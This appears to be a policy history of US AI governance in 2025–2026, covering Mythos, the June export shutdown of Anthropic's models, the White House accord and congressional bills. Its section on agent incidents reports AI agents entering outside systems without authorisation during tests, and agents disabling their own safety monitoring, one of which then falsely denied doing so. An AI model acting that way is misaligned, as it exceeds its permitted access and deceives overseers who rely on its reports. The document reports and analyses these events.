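Donald Trump returned to office promising to free AI companies from rules, and he revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. Less than seventeen months later, his commerce secretary forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline, and they stayed offline until government testers were satisfied with their safeguards. Congress had passed no law on the subject. The change began in April 2026 with a model unusually good at finding flaws in software.

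### Opportunity instead of safety

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026), a post on a commentator's blog, describes it as a 23-page deregulatory blueprint. The plan called for agencies to remove rules that slowed AI, speed up permits for data centres and promote American AI abroad.

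The administration broke with Biden's policy less completely than its speeches suggested. CAISI remained inside NIST and kept working with developers on voluntary tests. The Action Plan recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the government set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. Trump's order of June 2026 contains versions of both ideas. As Kingdon's account would predict, the proposals existed before officials became alarmed, but officials had no plan for a model they wanted to keep off the market.

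### Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also work out how to exploit them. Anthropic did not release it publicly. The company gave access to about 50 companies and other organisations through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

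Anthropic was an unlikely company to win the administration's attention. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that a judge blocked the order in March.

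Anthropic told Platformer that before launching Mythos it had briefed senior officials, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect banks, power plants and government networks (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). About a week before the announcement, Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent company, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms about the safety of their models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

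*How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2026) describes what may be the same call. Vance, alarmed by a White House briefing, told the chief executives that such models could let attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments weren't equipped to defend. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of the largest banks at the Treasury to make sure they were preparing (*Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, Bloomberg, 2026). Ten days later, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei.

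Mythos fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The announcement was sudden, and it revealed possible future harm. But nobody had been hurt, the danger had no particular location, and the company that built the model chose when to reveal it. As in Britain in 2023, a demonstration of a model's abilities was enough to change the agenda.

### Why a cyber threat moved officials

RAND's warnings about biological weapons and researchers' public statements about extinction had little effect on this administration. Mythos differed in several ways. First, a powerful official was already dealing with the problem.

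*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks warned Bessent that advanced models could endanger Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transferring money between banks. Fedwire carried more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026, in transfers averaging over $5 million, and no private system could replace it. Banks had been worrying about an outage for years. As treasury secretary, Bessent would have to deal with one, but it is much less clear which cabinet member would have to answer for an AI that escaped human control.

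The claim was also easy to check, because software owners can confirm that a flaw exists and then fix it. By June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The earlier warnings about biological weapons had no comparable proof.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had led Trump's AI policy, had often accused Anthropic of scaremongering, but he thought this warning was "more on the real side", Boak and O'Brien report. He reasoned that a model that gets better at writing code will also get better at finding mistakes in it, an argument that people could follow without believing that machines might turn against them.

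Finally, the government wanted to use the model itself. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's own label on Anthropic, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA, which had lost more than a third of its staff, did not have access. The MAUD report had a similar appeal in 1941 because it described both a danger and a weapon.

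Some officials suspected a sales technique, and one told Axios, in *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". Anthropic gained from the attention, but the British government's AISI had tested the model and called it a "step up" from earlier ones. The officials shaping AI policy also changed that spring. Sacks had given up his day-to-day role, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes influence passing to Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The abrupt policy change that followed fits Baumgartner and Jones's account.

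The new group was divided. Cairncross thought the Treasury was interfering, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The group's concern was also narrow. Officials had come to take AI-assisted cyberattacks seriously, but not necessarily the risk of losing control of AI.

### The order that Trump postponed

By early May the White House was discussing a formal review of new models. It briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its plans, and reportedly used Britain's testing arrangements as a template (The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI*). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the process to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The comparison appalled some of the administration's allies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would upend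 Trump's pro-growth policy.

Pressure also came from the other side of Trump's coalition. His former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 like-minded figures urged him to make testing mandatory.

Trump was due to sign an order on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had called Trump that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become licensing and slow the United States in its race with China. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

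Trump signed a revised version of the order on June 2 without a ceremony. The main visible change was that the review was cut from 90 days to 30. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the earlier testing as mandatory, but the leaked draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein quote already stated that it created no licensing power. Sacks's call therefore shortened the review for the companies without changing the kind of policy.

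### What Executive Order 14409 contains

Much of the order concerns the government's own computers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to improve their defences and told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into systems. The table covers the parts that affect developers, based on the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

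| Part of the order | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities | Outsiders cannot see the tests or the threshold |
| Designation | The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials | No definition and no appeal |
| Early access | Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners | What happens if officials find a serious problem |
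| Trusted partners | Developers and officials together choose who else gets the model early | How they choose |
| Clearinghouse | The Treasury, the NSA, CISA and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs | Where the money comes from |
| Licensing | Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | Whether officials may stop a release under some other law |

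The 30-day period ends when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, though news reports often described it as coming before public release. The government is meant to see a model first, followed by selected companies, such as banks and utilities, which use it to find and fix their own weaknesses before the public gets it.

The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do rather than on training compute, which Biden's order used. The threshold is classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model crosses it. The new order is narrower than Biden's because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model could be very good at helping someone make a pathogen, or at deceiving its testers, without becoming a covered frontier model.

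CAISI has only a supporting role, through NIST. This is odd because CAISI already tested models under agreements with developers, while the NSA mainly gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret systems. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that CAISI was short of money and had no confirmed director. The order came with no new funds, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse.

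The administration gave up little by denying any licensing power in the order. As Just Security argued, the president could not have created a mandatory permit without a statute to support it, and the order invoked none. The denial also applied only to the order itself, so officials could still use other laws against a model, and they did so ten days later.

### June 2026

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most capable model for the general public, with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It released a companion, Mythos 5, only to selected organisations. On June 10 Amodei published an essay asking for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others.

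The next day Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, called Bessent. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. On June 12, on Trump's instructions, Lutnick told Amodei to expect a letter imposing export controls. According to the Atlantic Council, the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. When Amodei called Lutnick to say the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the aim (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)).

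The administration and Anthropic disagree about almost everything else. In Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026), officials accuse Anthropic of failing to honour the new executive order and of releasing Fable despite knowing that a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. Officials were already annoyed that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access to Mythos, though a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had withdrawn that access without being threatened. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders told the administration in a letter that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, the government had singled out Anthropic for a problem common to the industry.

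Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first fixes inadequate and asked for more. Fable 5 returned on July 1. In exchange, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. The Commerce Department often explains export restrictions in the Federal Register, but it negotiated these terms in private.

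OpenAI followed on June 26, releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said officials had asked for it. OpenAI did not think such a process should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), but it complied. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release, which followed the next day. Google also let officials see a cyber model before its release on July 21.

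By mid-July officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approved releases. The clearinghouse also opened that week, about two weeks after its deadline.

### A framework that nobody could photograph

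The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. They finished about on time, and on August 4 they invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to the White House to go through it. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Officials told them that the government would not publish the framework. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not.

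Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two criteria. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the government limits which employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit near-final versions rather than early ones.

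Excluding open models leaves a serious gap. Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted in April that Chinese models with public weights would match Mythos within a year to eighteen months. The Chinese developer of such a model would have no reason to submit it to the NSA. Including American open models would have closed at least part of this gap, but it would have put their developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

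Companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory afterwards, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a fear that firms not invited to the meeting would not volunteer for the review because they knew even less about it.

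In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked for the review framework to be published (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026), but it was still secret in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A separate accord that the White House reached with developers in September was also nonbinding, and it had no deadlines until December (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

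### Is a voluntary review a licence?

A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation argued on June 26, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), that the order had really set up involuntary licensing, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* develops the claim furthest. It accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together the steps do, because officials set the standard, choose the early users and decide when the public gets a model. In its account, the treatment of Anthropic is the threat that makes other companies cooperate. The argument is not simply partisan, since the Foundation is on the right and the Center is on the left.

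On the scale from statements to a halt, the order's text is close to a voluntary commitment, but the practice in June was close to licensing. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's behaviour. The company wanted to release GPT-5.6 openly and said so, but held back because the government asked, two weeks after seeing a competitor go offline.

Pre-release review still differs from a real licence in some ways. No company has yet tested what happens if it refuses to submit a model. The June order applied to foreign nationals and reached Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were which, so a developer that verified nationality might have kept serving its American customers. No court has ruled on whether the government can use export controls to take a commercial service offline, because Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The government's power over releases therefore depends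 heavily on companies' reluctance to test its limits.

A real licence would in some ways be easier on developers, because they would know the criteria and could appeal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's version looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry missed Biden's approach.

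### Objections, and the case for the order

The Center for American Progress worries most that officials could abuse secret rules. They could give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or delay a model from a company that had offended the president while approving its rival's. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the government was fighting Anthropic in court when it imposed the controls, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the decision was about security or retaliation. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, objects that a government cannot regulate so important a technology with rules that are both secret and voluntary.

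Everyone lost access to Fable and Mythos, including foreign governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight" (quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). A week before the shutdown, Trump had signed a memorandum meant to ensure that no supplier could cut off AI that American forces depend on.

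Frazier and Rozenshtein made the best case for the order in May, when it seemed to have been abandoned. They accepted that a review delays companies that take part, that CAISI might lack the staff for it, and that choosing trusted partners lets officials favor some companies over others. They thought the review was worth these drawbacks, because a model that can find flaws faster than people can repair them is less dangerous if defenders get it first. They also argued that officials would intervene with or without an order, and that without a settled process they would do it in a panic. The shutdown in June supported the second argument, although Trump had signed the order ten days earlier. The process it promised was still seven weeks away.

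Most objections concern secrecy and improvisation rather than early testing, and the government could address them without giving up the tests. The Atlantic Council proposes publishing the criteria for restricting a model while keeping technical details classified. CAISI would carry out the reviews, and the Commerce Department could act only on CAISI's written findings. An emergency order would go to congressional committees within 48 hours and expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.

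Even a well-run review of this kind would address only the danger that somebody might misuse a model after its release. But in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had a finished product to send to the NSA for review.

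## Agent incidents and the White House accord, July to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers admitted that agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that can act on a computer, for example by running programs or filling in web forms. The review of nearly finished models that Trump set up in June under Executive Order 14409 came too late to catch such incidents. In the autumn, the White House responded with a new official name for AI, a promise signed by six companies, and a task force to follow up on the promise.

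### What the agents did, and who knew

In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during a test. Developers worldwide download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who tampered with those files could reach many more computers. Officials in Brussels learned of the break-in from a company's blog, and California's SB 53 did not require a report.

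In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Either OpenAI took months to notice what its agent had done, or it took months to tell the victim. The second failure would be much easier to fix, since telling a victim promptly requires no advances in AI research.

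Other developers disclosed similar incidents, including Meta in August. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation during evaluations.

OpenAI kept publishing cases. Fortune counted 19 by October 16, most of them from May or June, so much of the misbehaviour happened before the Hugging Face break-in became news. On October 20 OpenAI described two newer cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

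These counts can't be used to rank developers by how unruly their agents are, because a company that searches its test records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. But agents from three competing companies went beyond their test environments, so the cause is unlikely to be one careless team.

### Daily meetings and a reluctant president

By mid-September, senior administration officials had been meeting almost daily for months to work out possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The meetings can't all have been about runaway agents, because the administration was also dealing with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and writing its secret review framework. Still, few subjects get that much of senior officials' time.

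Trump himself did not want new rules, and that month he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this with Xi Jinping's position and argued that only the White House and its allies insisted that American AI development accelerate without governments setting ground rules. The White House differed from other governments more in its speeches than in its laws, since Britain also had no binding law on frontier models and China's frameworks on loss of control were voluntary.

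Some of the pressure on Trump came from the industry. Technology executives had suggested that frontier development should slow down or there would be a risk of losing control, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Trump objected that restrictions could give China an advantage, as The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) reports. If the companies policed themselves, he could respond to the incidents without changing his mind about regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

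### A new name and a signed promise

On September 29 Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and signed two documents, one of them an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". A week earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between two names, and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence".

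The order did not change the law. It uses "super intelligence" for whatever US law already defines as AI, so in official letters the term may now cover even a spam filter. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The order also instructs Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a new definition for Congress within 60 days, and this is the only part that might have legal effects. The new usage also confuses an existing debate, because the British MPs who want to ban superintelligence mean something far more capable than today's AI.

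The second document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later accounts list under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

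1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
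4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord covers training, which is its one real advantage over the June review and Biden's commitments. Those concentrated on testing models before release. British MPs would later name training as a gap in their own country's arrangements, and lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act covers it. The accord's clause on hacking clearly refers to the summer's incidents.

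Its weakness is that the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives a government or the public a right to see them. Trump fairly described the arrangement as "self-policing and morally binding", but a moral obligation carries no fine. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The signatories themselves wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, so a company that signed would find it awkward to oppose such a law on principle.

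### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate his administration's approach to AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said it would work with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure.

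The Force soon had to deal with an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications while under test, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force's leaders warned all the companies that they would not tolerate late reports, half-hearted fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

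Accounts differ on whether companies now have to report. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes a mandatory system, announced on October 9, with unclear penalties. But Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15. A task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies without a statute, so the warning was probably a demand rather than a rule.

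Companies had reasons to take the demand seriously anyway. They had watched the commerce secretary force two of Anthropic's models offline in June. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can also pursue companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a signatory that falsely told customers an outsider had audited its models. Nobody has tested that idea on the accord.

At the October meeting the Force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". The third subject is the closest of the three to loss of control, which the June order did not cover.

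### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the Force met the six companies. That evening the White House published a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene its independent board committee to review compliance.

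Oddly, companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Each company writes its own standards, and under the accord the auditor asks whether the controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could therefore truthfully report that weak controls were working as the company intended.

Listed companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But US law makes those companies follow common accounting standards, and a public board inspects their auditors. AI auditing has neither so far. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the timetable has no date for finishing an audit and does not define the "critical areas" that the new controls will monitor. The Force will communicate with the companies through the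 Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is convenient, but it lets the companies agree on their answers first.

The accord's text still asks for independent audits, which neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 made law in California. Some of the companies that fought SB 1047 have promised audits to a president who opposes regulation. They probably found a promise easier to accept than a law because breaking the promise carries no fine. The first deadline is more than three weeks away, so there is no record of compliance yet.

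The table separates the measures by what they oblige anyone to do.

| Measure | Who has to act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of September 29 | Federal agencies | Binding, but mainly a change of name |
| White House accord | Six companies | A promise, with no penalty |
| Warning about late notification | All AI companies | A demand, with no clear penalty |
| Timetable of December 3 | Six companies | A promise, part of which the companies only "aim" to meet |
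| CAISI becomes CAISSI | Nobody | A change of name |

### Who CAISSI answers to

The obvious body to check on the companies is the government's testing centre, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But it gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and has no permanent leader. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

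On October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the technology news site The Information that three of CAISSI's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time of the Mythos announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

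In November an Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two unnamed former officials. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being close to the president might bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but its statement mentioned the Super Intelligence Force and the science advisers' report, and said Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI".

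Two anonymous sources are thin evidence, though The Information's report, citing a White House official, supports their account. CAISSI has always belonged to a department run by a member of the cabinet, so it never had the independence of a court or a central bank. It has now stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If the White House did soften a finding, nobody outside could now compare the original with what the public was told. The administration also has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance with the accord.

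### Australia's reaction

Trump responded to the whole series of incidents by asking for self-policing. Australia reacted more sharply to a single incident, the Medicare breach. Its prime minister condemned the breach even though he considered its direct effects minor, and by November Information Age was describing plans for a crackdown on AI.

The two governments had different interests. The breached portal held data from Australia's public health scheme, and the agent belonged to an American company. Australia could demand tougher rules without handicapping a frontier developer of its own, whereas Trump saw American developers as his country's advantage over China. This explanation has limits, because California's attorney general has sued OpenAI even though the company is based there.

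Australia can regulate what OpenAI sells to Australians, but the failure happened during a foreign company's test, which an Australian product law might not cover. The EU has run into the same problem. A US requirement to contain agents during testing would protect Australia's Medicare better than most laws Australia could pass.

### Did the incidents work as focusing events?

The Hugging Face break-in fits Birkland's definition fairly well, because it was sudden, had an identifiable victim and showed that worse harm was possible. The Medicare breach is harder to classify. The definition requires policymakers and the public to learn of an event almost simultaneously, but that can be long after it happens, so a breach that stays hidden for months can still qualify. Its political effect then depends on when a company discloses it. If OpenAI had told Australia in June, the news would have come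 before the Hugging Face break-in and might have served as a warning.

The incidents were not rare either. New disclosures came in August, September and October, so they worked partly like the accumulating indicators that DeLeo and colleagues describe in epidemics. This repetition may explain why attention lasted. British ministers reported to Parliament on September 7, Washington and Beijing announced a channel for incidents that month, and the European Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in November. Downs's theory predicts that interest falls once people see what a solution requires. Interest had not fallen after five months, but the accord has required very little so far, so this is a weak test of his theory. Counts of newspaper stories and speeches, like those DeLeo and colleagues made for COVID-19, would show the trend in attention better than a list of official meetings.

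The incidents have not produced a federal law, but it is also too early to conclude that they failed. Members of Congress have already introduced bills in response, and the Oil Pollution Act took about 17 months to pass after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. The incidents quickly changed the policy agenda but had much less effect on the president's view of regulation. As we would expect from Kingdon's account, the measures he accepted were mostly old ones. Outside audits, safety teams and voluntary promises had all been under discussion since at least 2023.

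The accord's measures address some of the failures better than others. Controls on models in training apply at the right stage, since the agents got out during tests. They may not be enough for the agents that weakened their own monitoring, because an auditor will struggle to certify a control when the company cannot explain why its agent switched it off. None of the accord's four layers covers late disclosure. The reporting system that Michael is building should fill part of that gap, but it is meant to warn the US government. Under the terms announced so far, a company whose agent enters another Australian portal would have promised to fix its controls but not to tell Australia, though the Force would expect it to tell Washington promptly.

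## The US Congress, 2023–2026: from a licensing outline to bills with power to block models

Trump's officials answered the incidents of 2026 with promises partly because they had no statute to enforce. In May 2023, three weeks before Sunak announced his summit, a witness had told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Three and a half years later, Congress had still not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, although some members had written bills that would let the government block a model.

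### A company asks for a licence

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that he would create an agency that licensed any AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts to check that companies met them.

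The senators were friendly, but they asked about faked voices, elections, jobs and musicians' rights, and a licence for the largest models would do little about any of these. The witnesses disagreed too. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Critics outside the hearing suspected that OpenAI wanted licences because smaller competitors would struggle to get them.

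That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework. Under it, an independent body would license advanced general-purpose models and some high-risk uses of AI, and people harmed by AI could sue. The licensing plan never became a bill. Writing one would have meant deciding which models needed a licence and where the new body would sit. The Judiciary Committee could not settle those questions alone, because the Senate Commerce Committee oversees NIST and much of technology policy.

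Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, separately held nine closed "insight forums" between September and December 2023. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, where Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Everyone raised a hand, but the question was too general to show agreement on any particular policy. Only one forum dealt mainly with doomsday scenarios, while others covered copyright, elections, privacy and jobs.

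The forums led to a roadmap in May 2024, written by Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans. Its clearest proposal was to spend $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. It left regulation to the committees, so the Senate was no closer to agreeing on rules, with an election six months away. In July the Commerce Committee approved a bill to write the AI Safety Institute into law, but Congress adjourned without passing it.

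On December 19, 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a more ambitious bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill cites testimony from September 2023 that the government might lack the authority to deal with extreme risks from frontier models. That Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

Lobbying and fear of China also slowed Congress down, though it is hard to say by how much. About 450 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as the year before. The argument about China became stronger after Trump returned to office. In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again, at a hearing on winning the AI race, and this time said requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Republican leaders spent much of that year trying to override state AI laws.

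Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025, proposing a mandatory test instead of a licence. Their bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme, according to AGORA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that testers would look for loss of control, "scheming behavior" and threats to critical infrastructure. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the two senators were still asking for a vote a year later.

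### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 gave members of Congress a more definite problem, and 35 of them signed a letter in response in May. The White House was also changing its position. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* recalls that in March it had told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI. By early June, the White House was setting up reviews of frontier models.

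On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is introduced as a bill. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The compromise included a clause overriding state laws on AI development, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the clause brought Trahan significant criticism. Companies objected to the audits, while some safety groups supported the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

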